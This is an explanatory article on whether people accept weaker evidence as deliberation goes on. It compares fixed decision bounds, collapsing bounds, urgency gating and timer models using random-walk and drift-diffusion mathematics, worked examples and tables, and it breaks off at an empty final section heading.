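# Collapsing decision bounds and urgency signals: do people accept weaker evidence as deliberation goes on?

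## How a decision to stop deliberating is modelled

The decision bound, or criterion, is the amount of evidence at which a person stops deliberating and chooses. A fixed bound stays the same throughout a decision, while a collapsing bound falls as time passes, so that someone who has deliberated for a long while accepts evidence they would have found too weak at the start. A related idea, the urgency signal, is a push towards responding that grows with elapsed time and does not depend on which option the evidence favours. Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about which of these describes human decisions, and most of them argue about it using one family of simple mathematical models.

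The suspicion that restraint weakens during deliberation is older than those models. In 1943 the psychologists Dorwin Cartwright and Leon Festinger described a decision as a struggle between fluctuating forces, one for each option. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem they faced. If people chose at the slightest imbalance between the forces, deciding slowly would not improve accuracy, yet slower decisions tend to be more accurate. Cartwright and Festinger therefore added a restraining force, which the stronger side has to overcome and which a person can adjust for speed or accuracy. They suspected that the longer a person remains undecided, "the weaker are the restraining forces against leaving" the region of indecision, but they did not commit to a shape for the decline. Later theorists stopped describing decisions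 in terms of forces and represented the restraint as a threshold.

### A running total between two bounds

The simplest model of this kind is a random walk. Evidence arrives in separate pieces, each pointing to one of two options, A or B. The person keeps a running total, adding 1 for each piece that points to A and subtracting 1 for each that points to B, so the total is the number of pieces for A minus the number for B. The person chooses A when the total reaches some number +θ, chooses B when it reaches −θ, and takes another piece of evidence while it is in between.

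The evidence is noisy, so some pieces point to the wrong option. Suppose each piece points the right way with probability 0.6. The total then moves towards the correct bound by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per piece. This average speed is called the drift rate. It is higher for easier decisions, and zero when the pieces are no better than coin flips.

Noise can also carry the total to the wrong bound. This happens less often when the bounds are further from zero, because more misleading noise has to accumulate, but the total also takes longer to reach a bound. In the random walk, the position of the bounds sets the trade-off between speed and accuracy, which Cartwright and Festinger needed a separate force to explain.

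### What a given total is worth

During the Second World War, the statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard independently developed a stopping rule for testing one hypothesis against another, the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of all the data so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other. The tester keeps sampling while this ratio lies between two limits chosen beforehand, and once it passes a limit, accepts the hypothesis on that side. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) show in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that this is a random walk, because taking logarithms turns the product of ratios into a sum, to which each new observation adds a term. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

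If each piece of evidence has a 0.6 probability of pointing to the correct option, a piece pointing to A is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable when A is correct as when B is correct, so it multiplies the odds on A by 1.5. A piece pointing to B divides them by 1.5. Someone who starts at even odds and reaches a net count of 5 in favour of A has odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and will be right 88% of the time if they choose A.

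Five pieces out of five for A give those odds, and so do fifteen for A against ten for B. Once the person knows the total, the number of samples behind it adds no information about which answer is correct. A bound on evidence is therefore also a bound on the odds of being right, provided that the person knows how hard the case is. When every decision in a series has the same difficulty, the best action therefore depends only on the total, so a constant bound earns the most reward per unit of time, as Malhotra and colleagues explain.

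To find how long the walk lasts, one can borrow from an old problem in probability, the gambler's ruin. A gambler wins or loses one unit at each play and stops on going broke or on reaching a target. Ma (2026), in *First Step Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, derives the chance of reaching the target and the average length of the game. A person with bounds at +5 and −5 is in the position of a gambler who starts with 5 units and aims for 10. With equal distances on both sides the formulas shrink to something manageable. If p is the probability that a piece points the right way and q = 1 − p, then

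chance of being right = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^θ)

average number of samples = θ × (2 × chance of being right − 1) / (p − q)

The second formula divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the average position of the total at stopping, counting wrong answers as negative, and the speed is the drift rate, p − q. For p = 0.6, the formulas give the following.

| Net count at which the person stops | Odds of being right | Share of answers right | Average number of samples |
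|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% | 13.4 |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% | 19.2 |

The higher accuracy already is, the more samples it takes to raise it further. Moving the bound from 1 to 2 adds nine percentage points for fewer than three extra samples, while moving it from 4 to 5 adds about five points for nearly six. The table also gives some idea of how many samples Wald's rule saves. A person who fixed the number of samples in advance and went with the majority would need about 35 to be right 88% of the time. Stopping at a margin of 5 gives the same accuracy with 19 samples on average, because the clear cases end early.

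If the bound falls from 5 to 2 during deliberation, decisions that end early, at a count of 5, are still right 88% of the time, but those that continue until a count of 2 is enough are right 69% of the time. An answer reached after twenty samples, eleven one way and nine the other, is exactly as likely to be right as one based on two samples that agree, because the count is 2 in both cases.

All of this depends on the person knowing the 0.6. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) point out in their review, *Diffusion Decision Model*, that Wald's optimality result covers only choices between alternatives whose properties are known. It does not cover a series of easy and hard cases in random order, unless the person can somehow set a separate bound for each difficulty.

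A small change to the example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that half the cases are of the 0.6 kind and half are easier, with pieces that point the right way with probability 0.8, and that nothing marks which is which. A total of 5 after five samples now means a 97% chance of being right, since a clean run like that usually comes from an easy case. The same total after 25 samples means 89%, because the case is by then very probably a hard one. So a fixed bound on evidence is no longer a fixed bound on the odds, and late answers come out worse than early ones although the person's criterion has not moved at all. (The same fact, that elapsed time hints at difficulty, is what can make a falling bound the better policy in a mixed series.)

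### The drift-diffusion model

If the pieces of evidence become smaller and arrive faster, the random walk turns into a continuous process, the drift-diffusion model. The entry on it in OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, compares it to a tug-of-war: the rope jerks back and forth, and the contest ends when one side has pulled it far enough. In the notation of Bogacz and colleagues, the total x starts at zero and changes over each short interval dt by

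dx = A dt + c dW

Here A is the drift rate, the average gain in evidence for the correct option per unit of time. The term c dW is random noise with an average of zero, and c sets its size. The person chooses when x reaches a bound at +z or −z. Two formulas then serve the same purpose as the table above.

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2Az/c²))

average decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

The quantity e^(2Az/c²) is the odds of being right on reaching the bound, like 1.5⁵ in the example. In an illustration by Bogacz and colleagues, drift, noise and bound are all set to 1, which gives 12% errors and an average decision time of 0.76 units. Halving the bound raises the error rate to 27% and cuts the time to 0.23. Which bound is better depends on how much the person values speed relative to accuracy.

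Researchers model response time as the sum of decision time and non-decision time, which is the time people need to take in what is in front of them and to press the button. They record only the choice and the total response time. In the usual tasks they can't observe the walk itself, so they have to infer the drift rate, the bounds and the non-decision time from the pattern of many responses.

The most common of these tasks uses a cloud of moving dots. Some drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the participant reports the common direction. The experimenter changes the drift rate by changing the share of dots that move together. When researchers fit the model to such data, they usually add a few refinements, which Ratcliff and colleagues describe. The total may start closer to one bound than to the other, for example when a person expects one answer to be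 more common. The drift rate, the starting point and the non-decision time may also vary somewhat between trials, because attention and the stimulus vary too.

In the basic model, evidence from the first moment counts as much towards the total, x, as evidence from the last. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* (Zhang, 2012) reviews a variant, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, which adds a term, λx dt, to the change in x. When λ is negative, the total keeps decaying towards a resting level and early evidence fades, which is called leak. With a strong leak, a choice depends mostly on the most recent evidence.

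Ratcliff and colleagues limit the model to fast choices that take less than a second or two, such as whether to steer left or right round a car. They distinguish these from choices people deliberate over at length, such as which car to buy or which candidate to vote for. It is unclear how much of the mathematics applies to these slower choices.

### Three accounts of the criterion

Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015), in *Of monkeys and men*, set the three main positions side by side.

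According to the fixed-bound account, the person sets the bound before the evidence arrives and does not change it, so a slow decision ends with as much evidence behind it as a fast one. Researchers took this account for granted in almost all uses of the model for nearly forty years.

In the collapsing-bound account, the bound falls during the decision, so a slow decision ends with less evidence behind it than a fast one. The bound may fall because each further moment of deliberation has a cost, a hypothesis that Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) test in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*.

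According to the urgency-gating account, people hardly accumulate evidence, but instead multiply recent evidence by an urgency signal that grows with time and respond when the product passes a constant threshold. Evidence too weak to trigger a response early in the decision can therefore trigger one later.

Boehm and colleagues class collapsing bounds and urgency signals together as forms of a "dynamic criterion", because their predictions are much closer to each other than to those of a fixed bound. Some models add the urgency signal to the evidence instead of multiplying the two, as urgency gating does, and adding it is nearly equivalent to lowering the bound. Collapsing bounds and urgency gating differ more in memory. With a collapsing bound and no leak, the person still has the whole running total at the end, whereas under urgency gating most of the early evidence has been lost.

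### A falling bound and a low one

People can also lower their criterion before a decision starts, which is easy to confuse with a collapse. Someone told to hurry sets the bounds closer together from the outset, which is how researchers who fit the diffusion model usually explain the effect of such instructions. Ratcliff and colleagues report that in many tasks older adults are slower largely because they set their bounds further apart, while their evidence is no worse. Neither effect requires the bounds to move once evidence starts coming in.

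A low bound can also be sensible. In the analysis that Malhotra and colleagues use, the bound that earns the most reward per unit of time is low for very easy cases, where one or two samples are enough to decide, and higher for harder ones. It falls again as cases become nearly impossible, and when the evidence is worthless, the best policy is to guess at once.

In the 0.6 example, one person's bound might slide from 5 to 2 during each decision, while another's stays at 3. Both decide faster than someone who always waits for 5, but they make more mistakes. The person with the fixed bound is right 77% of the time, however long the decision takes. The person with the sliding bound is right 88% of the time when a decision ends at once and 69% when it takes a long time. An experimenter who looked only at average speed and accuracy could easily mistake one for the other.

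Looking at more than averages does not always settle the question either. Malhotra and colleagues mention a reanalysis of several discrimination experiments in which the data fitted best if participants either lowered their bounds during a trial or only varied them between trials. Similarly, someone who is tired or has other cases waiting might start every case with a lower bound, or start with the usual bound and lower it sooner. A drop in overall accuracy would be consistent with both. Telling them apart requires comparing the same person's early and late decisions on cases of the same difficulty.

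## The case for a fixed criterion

Psychologists who defend the fixed bound, including Roger Ratcliff, Philip Smith, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Scott Brown and Guy Hawkins, treat it as the default and want evidence before adding anything to it. They do not claim that people never lower their criterion partway through a decision. Boehm and colleagues, including Hawkins, Brown and Wagenmakers, find the theoretical arguments for growing impatience compelling but the data less clear.

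One argument for a fixed criterion is that a constant bound is sometimes the best possible policy, as it is in Wald's test. The conditions, given in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Strzalecki, 2019), are that the noise and the penalty for each further moment are constant, and that the person believes the drift rate has only two possible values, one for each answer. In the random walk, this describes someone who knows that each piece of evidence is right with probability 0.6. That person has no reason to move the bound as time passes, because neither the odds at a given total nor the penalty for another sample changes.

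Few situations outside the laboratory meet these conditions, and many experiments don't either, because they mix easy and hard trials. The argument also assumes that people try to maximize their reward per unit of time. Boehm and colleagues cite studies in which participants set their bounds near the level that achieves this maximum, but some participants, at least before they knew the task well, set them too high and gave up reward for accuracy. Smith and Ratcliff (2025) also criticize reward rate as a standard for how people set their criteria, so defenders of a fixed criterion rely little on the claim that it is optimal.

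The case for a fixed criterion rests largely on the model's record. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (Hawkins, Brown, Ratcliff, Wagenmakers and Forstmann, 2015) reports no systematic misfit in nearly 50 years of tests, on decisions about consumer goods, eyewitness testimony, memories and dozens of other matters. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* adds that researchers have applied the model to implicit racial associations and to the effect of alcohol on detecting movement.

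This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because for most of that time researchers fitted only the fixed bound. They found that it fit well enough, but didn't test whether a falling bound would have done worse. When Hawkins and colleagues fitted both in 2015, the fixed bound did better overall, though not in every task. Some fields still have few direct comparisons. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of decisions in traffic, covers five publications that tried both kinds of bound. The fixed bound did better in two of them, and in a third the result depended on the measure of fit.

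A fixed bound is also simpler because one number describes it, whereas a collapsing bound needs a function of time that specifies when the fall begins, how steep it is and where it ends. With these extra parameters, a model can fit noise in the data, so defenders of the fixed bound ask for a clear gain in fit before they accept a collapsing one.

### Slow errors without a falling bound

Studies commonly find that wrong answers tend to take longer than right ones among trials of the same difficulty, which seems to call for a falling bound. *Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning* (2024) describes this pattern as a critical challenge for many models. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) point out in *Winner Takes All!* that the basic fixed-bound model wrongly predicts identical response times for right and wrong answers.

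In the random walk, someone who always stops at a net count of 5 is right 88% of the time, whether the decision lasts 5 samples or 55. Because this proportion is the same at every length, right and wrong answers take equally long on average.

*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) proves that, for a person with a single drift rate, slower choices are less accurate if and only if the bound falls. If everyone had a single drift rate, we could therefore tell whether the bound falls by checking whether slower choices are less accurate.

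Ratcliff offered another explanation in 1978, in a model of recognition memory. People recognise some items more easily than others, so Ratcliff let the drift rate vary from trial to trial and kept the bound fixed.

Suppose half the cases in a series are easy, with each piece of evidence right with probability 0.6, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.52. The person cannot tell which is which and always stops at a net count of 5. As in the earlier example, the person gets 88% of the easy cases right, after about 19 samples. Hard cases take about 25 samples, and the person gets 60% of them right. Within each group, accuracy is the same however many samples a decision takes, but easy cases tend to finish sooner, so hard cases make up a growing share of those still undecided.

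| Samples before the answer | Share of these answers that are to hard cases | Share of these answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 76% |
| 25 | 52% | 74% |
| 45 | 61% | 71% |
| 65 | 70% | 68% |

Wrong answers also take longer than right ones, averaging 23.4 samples against 21.4, because more than three-quarters of the errors come from hard cases.

The decline in the table is modest, eight points over a range that includes all but about 3% of decisions. It gets steeper when difficulty varies more. In Ratcliff's model, drift rates follow a bell curve instead of taking just two values. If the curve has mean A and standard deviation η, and the total starts midway between bounds at +z and −z, then for an answer that takes a decision time of t,

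odds of being right = e^(2Az/(c² + η²t))

where c is the size of the noise, as before. If η is zero, time drops out and the odds are the same for every answer. Otherwise they slide towards even. With A, z, c and η all set to 1, the fastest answers are right 88% of the time, those at t = 1 are right 73% of the time and those at t = 3 are right 62% of the time. Now take someone whose drift rate never varies but whose bound falls from 1 to a half at t = 1 and to a quarter at t = 3. That person's accuracy at those times is exactly the same.

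Even a steep decline in accuracy with response time is weak evidence for a falling criterion. Comparing only trials of the same difficulty reduces the problem but does not remove it, because attention and the stimulus still vary between trials that an experimenter classes as equally hard. Simulations in *Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning* show that an urgency signal can also produce slow errors. To tell a fixed criterion from a falling one, researchers need other data, such as the full distribution of response times or a direct measure of the evidence.

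Even a direct view can mislead a researcher who is wrong about what people are counting. In a race model, each option has its own total, and the person chooses whichever reaches its threshold first. Suppose each piece of evidence adds 1 to the total for either A or B, and the person stops when one total reaches 10. A decision that takes 12 samples ends at 10 to 2, a difference of 8, while one that takes 19 samples ends at 10 to 9, a difference of 1. A researcher who thought the person was tracking the difference would see a bound that drops by 1 with each additional sample. *Differences in Evidence Representations Give Rise to the Illusion* demonstrates this problem with mathematical analysis, simulations and reanalyses of three data sets, and calls it the "collapsing boundary illusion".

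The illusion is only about the mechanism, though. A person who stops at 10 to 9 really has accepted weaker evidence than one who stops at 10 to 2. If each piece of evidence is right with probability 0.6, the odds that the choice is correct are 1.5 to 1 in the first case and about 26 to 1 in the second.

### A timer that races the evidence

Deadlines are a problem for a fixed bound. If someone has two seconds to answer and the accumulated evidence is still near zero when time runs out, the basic model has no way to produce a response. Hawkins and Heathcote's timed racing diffusion model, proposed in *Racing against the clock* (2021), keeps the evidence threshold constant and adds a clock, so either enough evidence or enough elapsed time can end a decision.

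Three noisy totals accumulate at the same time. One tracks evidence for option A, another tracks evidence for option B, and the third, the timer, grows at a steady average rate regardless of the evidence. If the total for A or B reaches its threshold first, the person chooses that option. If the timer reaches its threshold first, evidence collection stops and the person guesses. Hawkins, Mittner and colleagues (2022), in *Self-reported mind wandering reflects executive control and selective attention*, describe the timer's threshold as the amount of time a person is willing to commit to collecting evidence.

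Li, McHaney and colleagues (2022), in *Tree Shrews as an Animal Model for Studying Perceptual Decision-Making*, write the model out in full. In slightly simplified notation, the probability density of choosing A at time t is

f_A(t) × S_B(t) × S_T(t) + g × f_T(t) × S_A(t) × S_B(t)

Here f is the density for a total to reach its threshold at time t, S is the probability that it has not yet done so, and T stands for the timer. The term before the plus sign covers decisions that A's evidence triggers, and the term after it covers decisions that the timer triggers, where g is the chance that the person then picks A. For a pure guess, g is one half. Li and colleagues also let the person lean towards whichever option is ahead.

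Hawkins and Heathcote presented the idea in *The timed racing diffusion model of decision making* (2020) at a conference a year earlier, and one commenter found it a little hard to distinguish from collapsing bounds. Both accounts let people give up on long cases, but they differ in how much evidence people have when they do.

Under a collapsing bound, the evidence at stopping shrinks gradually as decisions get longer, and the person always chooses the option that is ahead. With a timer, some late choices are made because the evidence has reached its full threshold, and others because time has run out with the evidence anywhere below it. A person who guesses at random when time runs out will often choose the option that is behind. If the person in the mixed series above had a timer that always went off after 45 samples, it would end about 9% of decisions. The person would get half of those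 right by guessing, or 58% by choosing the option that was ahead, while decisions that reached the bound of 5 at that moment would be right 71% of the time. A less regular timer would spread these forced answers over a range of times.

The two accounts also differ about the start of a decision. A collapsing bound is highest at the start, so the quickest answers have the most evidence behind them. A noisy timer sometimes goes off far too early and causes quick guesses. Li and colleagues saw such guesses in nine tree shrews, small mammals that are closer to primates than rodents are. The animals licked a spout to report which of two patterns had the higher contrast. Some had to wait a fixed four seconds after an error, and these made occasional fast guesses. For others, faster errors led to longer waits, which suppressed the guessing. In the fitted model, the timer's speed accounted for the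 difference. This result gives some support to a process that runs independently of the evidence, but it comes from animals that guessed early, not from people who deliberated for too long.

If the timer is a real sense of time, people should also use it in tasks where they only estimate intervals. Heathcote and Matzke report that people who were more precise at producing a set interval also had more precise timers in the decision model. Someone with a collapsing bound must also track time, but collapsing-bound models leave this implicit, which makes it harder to test.

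Not every test has supported the timer. Stevenson, Miletić and Forstmann (2021), in *Time is of the essence*, added a timer to a model of learning by trial and error and fitted it to two experiments with time pressure. In one of them, 23 students earned nothing on the speeded trials if they took longer than 600 milliseconds. Stevenson and colleagues found no compelling evidence for the timer, though one would expect it to be useful under such a deadline. This held whether the timer triggered random guesses or choices that followed the evidence so far.

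Hawkins and Heathcote also argue that the timer makes drift variability unnecessary, and they note that critics find it ad hoc and hard to estimate. This weakens the claim that a fixed bound is simpler, since the version researchers usually fit has also needed additions. Defenders of a fixed bound now have two competing explanations of slow errors, which are that the slow cases are harder or that some of the slow answers are guesses.

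### When the evidence is no use

The main objection to a fixed bound is that it can keep a person deliberating when more time won't resolve the case. Boehm and colleagues take the argument from Michael Shadlen and Roozbeh Kiani, who argue that when difficulty varies, a bound high enough for accuracy makes people spend far too long on weak evidence, while a lower one leads to too many errors.

The time a person spends on uninformative evidence depends on the bound. Even if each piece of evidence is no better than a coin flip, the total eventually reaches +θ or −θ by chance, after θ² samples on average. With a bound of 5, the person takes an average of 25 samples to reach an answer that is right half the time, hardly more than when each sample has a 0.52 chance of favoring the correct answer. More cautious people take much longer, averaging 100 samples at a bound of 10 and 400 at a bound of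 20. Worse, if evidence stops arriving before the total reaches a strictly fixed bound, the person never answers.

One reply is that a fixed bound may lose little in practice. Boehm and colleagues cite work by Jochen Ditterich suggesting that a falling bound might earn only slightly more. The difference must depend on how often hopeless cases come up. Someone who meets one every few minutes would lose more time by waiting each one out than someone who meets one in a hundred cases.

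Defenders also doubt that concern for reward drives people to give up. Most studies that explain a falling bound this way did not vary the rewards. Boehm and colleagues single out one in which participants received the same pay however well they did, yet were modelled as maximising reward. This is a fair criticism of the explanation, but it does not show that people in such a task hold their criterion steady.

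The timer is the more direct reply, because it ends hopeless cases without changing the evidence threshold. But it is also a large concession, because a person who stops when time runs out may answer with very little evidence or none, and the fixed threshold does not determine when those decisions end.

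## The case for a criterion that falls with time

Michael Shadlen, Jan Drugowitsch, Alexandre Pouget, Rafal Bogacz, Gaurav Malhotra and others who argue for a falling bound also start from hopeless cases. If nothing marks a case as hopeless, the main clue is that the decision is taking a long time. Someone who uses this clue will settle for less evidence as time passes, and these researchers have worked out when that is the best policy.

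"Best" here usually means earning the most reward per unit of time, whereas in Wald's test it means using the fewest samples for a given error rate. *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* points out that someone with a fixed amount of time but no fixed number of decisions to make may care more about the rate of correct decisions than about getting each one right.

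### The value of one more sample

At any moment, the person bases the decision on a state, s, which consists of the evidence so far, x, and the elapsed time, t. The order in which the evidence came doesn't matter.

In each state the person can choose one option, choose the other, or go on sampling. They should stop as soon as choosing now is worth at least as much as they can expect from continuing, minus the cost of the time that continuing takes. The Bellman equation, a standard tool for problems in which each action affects later ones, puts this rule into symbols. Kira and colleagues write it for people who watch moving dots and report the direction with an eye movement:

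V(s) = max { Q(s, left), Q(s, right), Q(s, fix) }

Q(s, left) = p_left(correct | s) · R_c + p_left(error | s) · R_e − ρ · (μ_ITI + μ_misc + μ_nd)

Q(s, right) = p_right(correct | s) · R_c + p_right(error | s) · R_e − ρ · (μ_ITI + μ_misc + μ_nd)

Q(s, fix) = E[V(s′) | s] − ρ · δt

V(s) is the value of being in state s for someone who acts as well as possible from then on, and each Q is the value of one action. The first two terms of Q(s, left) add up to the expected points from answering "left" now. The first is the chance of being right times the points for a right answer, R_c, and the second is the chance of being wrong times the points for an error, R_e. In this task R_c is +1 and R_e is −1.

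The term ρ is the person's average earnings per second, which is what they give up for each extra second they spend deciding. Someone who earns 0.2 points a second gives up 0.1 points by watching for another half second, as much as they would lose if their accuracy fell by five percentage points. The μ terms are the average durations of the pause between trials, various steps of the procedure, and the non-decision time. Together they add about three seconds before the next decision can begin, whichever answer the person gives.

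To "fix" is to keep looking at the central point for a short time δt while more evidence comes in. The person can't predict the next state, s′, exactly, so the equation takes the expected value over all possible next states and subtracts a penalty for the time spent.

No simple formula solves the equation in general, but a computer can solve it by working backwards in time. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, assume that the person has to choose at some very late time, such as ten seconds if everyone answers within two. At that time, the value of each state is the value of choosing. They use these values to calculate the values one step earlier, and repeat this until they reach the start. The earning rate ρ depends on the policy, so they guess ρ, solve the equation, and adjust the guess until the result is consistent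 with it. The bound is the line between the states in which the person should wait and those in which they should choose.

In Kira and colleagues' equation, the penalty for each second of watching stays the same throughout a decision, so the bound can fall only if the same evidence is worth a different amount later on.

### What a delay reveals

Suppose that in half the cases the samples carry no information, so each is equally likely to point to A or B. In the other half, each sample points to the correct answer with probability 0.7. The person knows about this mixture but not which kind of case they are facing. The first four samples all point to A.

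Four samples for A could come from three kinds of case. An uninformative case has a prior probability of one half and produces four samples for A with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. An informative case in which A is correct has a prior of one quarter and produces them with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.2401. An informative case in which B is correct also has a prior of one quarter and produces them with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081. After weighting by the priors, the informative cases make up 67% of the total. A is correct in nearly all of those and in half of the uninformative ones, so the probability that A is correct is 81%.

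Suppose the person reaches the same net count of 4 after twenty samples, with twelve for A and eight for B. If the case is informative, this is as strong as four out of four, and the odds on A are still about 30 to 1. But a fair coin often splits twelve to eight, so the chance that the case is informative has dropped to 33%, and the chance that A is correct is only 65%.

Someone who is less sure should be readier to stop here because more samples can't help with an uninformative case, and in an informative one there is as much left to learn at a count of 4 whenever the person reaches it. The expected gain in accuracy from any further sampling is therefore proportional to the chance that the case is informative. That chance has halved, while the cost of a sample has not changed.

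Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) solve the equation for this mixture in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, a theoretical paper published alongside their experiments. They set a pause of 150 samples between cases and give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The best bound starts at 4 and reaches zero at sample 44. They find the steps in between by working the equation backwards.

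| Samples so far | Net count that is now enough | Chance of being right on stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 81% |
| 11 | 3 | 68% |
| 20 | 2 | 57% |
| 29 | 1 | 52% |
| 44 | 0 | 50% |

A short calculation confirms the last row. With the count at zero, one more sample raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points if the case is informative and by nothing if it isn't. After 44 tied samples, the chance that the case is informative is 2.1%, so another sample adds about 0.42 points. The person is right about 73% of the time, and each case takes about as long as 160 samples, including the pause, so spending the time for one sample on other cases would add about 0.45 points. At sample 42, the gain from continuing would have been 0.50 points, just enough to justify another sample.

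Malhotra and colleagues' main result is that uncertainty about difficulty is enough to make the best bound change over time, even for a person who has no deadline and loses only time by sampling. They also prove that if any of the cases are completely uninformative, the best bound must eventually fall to zero.

Skipping a difficult case can be even better than guessing. When Malhotra and colleagues let the person skip a case without answering, followed by a pause as long as 20 samples, the best policy was to skip cases that had gone on for a long time with little evidence either way. When the pause was as long as 40 samples, it was always better to guess than to skip.

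### Deadlines and rising costs

A deadline lowers the bound even if every case is equally hard. Suppose someone has a net count of 3 for A and will get exactly three more samples. Even if all three favor B, they will only produce a tie, which is no reason to switch, so waiting for them would waste time. The bound should therefore never be higher than the number of samples left.

People often don't know exactly when they will run out of time. Peter Frazier and Angela Yu analysed this problem in 2008, with a deadline drawn from a known distribution and a penalty for missing it. According to Malhotra and colleagues' summary, the best bound falls throughout, and more steeply when the deadline is earlier on average or harder to predict. Kira and colleagues include the same risk in their equation for an experiment in which they cancelled some trials without warning if people took too long. Each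 further moment of watching carries some chance that the trial ends with no points, which lowers the value of waiting.

The penalty for sampling can also grow, for instance if concentrating gets harder. Drugowitsch and colleagues add a term for this to the penalty for waiting, so that a short time δt carries a total penalty of c(t) · δt + ρ · δt, where c(t) can change during the decision. When c(t) rises, the person should require less evidence to choose than they did earlier.

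They then inferred the cost from behaviour instead of assuming a cost and deriving the bound. They used the responses of two monkeys and six people to estimate how likely an answer was to be right at each moment, then calculated the cost that would make stopping at that level of confidence the best policy. This cost was roughly constant at first and then rose.

This measures cost only if people were maximising reward, which is uncertain for the six human participants, whose pay did not depend on their performance. Drugowitsch and colleagues repeated the analysis with different penalties for errors and found the same overall pattern.

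*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, by Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki, raises a more basic difficulty. It proves that every bound, even one that rises or wobbles, is the best policy under some cost function. A researcher who is free to choose the cost can therefore explain any behaviour as optimal. Drugowitsch and colleagues' theory does make some predictions that don't depend on the choice of cost. For example, the bound at a given moment should be the same in easy and hard trials, because the person doesn't know which kind of trial it is. But to show that a rising cost explains the falling bound, researchers need to measure the cost independently of the decisions.

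### Choices between things of unknown value

In the examples so far, a right answer is always worth the same. Choosing between two apartments or two lunches is different, because a mistake matters little when the options are nearly equal. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* compares two people making such a choice, one who knows how far apart the options are in value but not which is better, and one who knows neither.

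Suppose that after a long time the running total is still near zero. The first person, who knows that one option is better by a fixed amount, puts this down to bad luck and has no reason to move the bound. The second concludes that the options are probably about equally good and the choice hardly matters, so their best bound falls towards zero.

The paper gives a close approximation to this falling bound:

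b(t) = 1 / (2cα² · (1/σ₀² + t/α²))

Here c is the cost of sampling per unit of time, α is the size of the noise, and σ₀ is the spread of values the person expects before sampling. Once t is large, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. With c = 0.05 and α = σ₀ = 1, the formula becomes 10/(1 + t), so the person needs a total of 5 at t = 1, 2 at t = 4 and 1 at t = 9. The estimated difference in value at those times shrinks faster, from 2.5 to 0.4 to 0.1.

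A larger σ₀ raises the bound. People expect apartments to differ in value more than lunches do, so they should take longer over two apartments than over two lunches even if the actual difference is the same.

Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, also find a falling bound, which they explain by the person learning less from each new sample. If α and σ₀ are both 1, the variance of the person's estimate of an option's value is 1/(1 + t). The first unit of time cuts the variance from 1 to 0.5, while the tenth cuts it only from 0.1 to about 0.09.

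Tajima and colleagues also consider a person who has a fixed period and can make as many choices as will fit. Each second then costs c + ρ instead of c, and the bound should fall faster. It should fall faster still if the options are good on average, because there is more to gain from getting to the next pair. If the number of choices is fixed and the time is not, the person should treat each choice as if it were the only one. Other waiting choices are therefore a reason to hurry only if finishing one early makes room for another that would otherwise be lost, or if delay has some cost of its own.

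### When the bound should stay level or rise

When difficulty is unknown, the best bound may fall, rise or stay constant over time. Each level of difficulty has its own best constant bound, and in a mixture of two levels the best bound starts near or between these two. If it then moves, it moves towards the one for hard cases, because the longer a case stays undecided, the more likely it is to be hard. The bound therefore falls if the constant bound for hard cases is the lower of the two, and rises otherwise.

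Malhotra and colleagues worked through a number of mixtures, in all of which the two kinds of case were equally common.

| Chance that a sample is right in easy and in hard cases | Best bound as time passes |
|---|---|
| 0.7 in every case | Constant at 5 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | Falls from 4 to 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.52, or 0.7 and 0.55 | Falls a little, then almost level |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | Constant at 5, at least for the first 50 samples |
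| 0.95 and 0.6 | Rises from 4 to 6, then level |

The best bound falls substantially only if some cases are nearly impossible to judge. If the hard cases are less difficult than that, extra samples are still worth waiting for. With more than two levels of difficulty, the best bound can rise, level off and then fall.

In the last row of the table, the person requires more evidence as time goes on but is less likely to be right. When four samples out of four favor A, there is a 97% chance that A is correct. When the count reaches 6 late, the case is almost certainly a hard one, and the chance is only 92%. Because the required evidence can rise while confidence falls, researchers who ask whether people accept "weaker evidence" late in a decision need to say whether they mean less evidence or lower confidence.

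The best criterion also depends on how likely each answer is beforehand. If A is correct in 70% of cases and some cases are uninformative, a long delay suggests that the samples are unreliable and that the person should rely on the 70% instead. The evidence needed to choose A therefore falls over time, while the evidence needed to choose B rises. Eventually it is best to choose A even if the samples slightly favour B.

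All these results assume that the quality of the evidence stays the same during a decision. *Normative decision rules in changing environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2022) covers decisions in which conditions change. The Bellman equation implies that a person who expects better evidence soon should wait for it. Someone with a count of 3 from samples that are right 60% of the time has a 77% chance of being right. If they know that the next sample will be right 90% of the time, waiting for it and following it raises their chance to 90%. The bound should therefore rise just before the evidence improves and fall afterwards.

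### How much a falling bound earns

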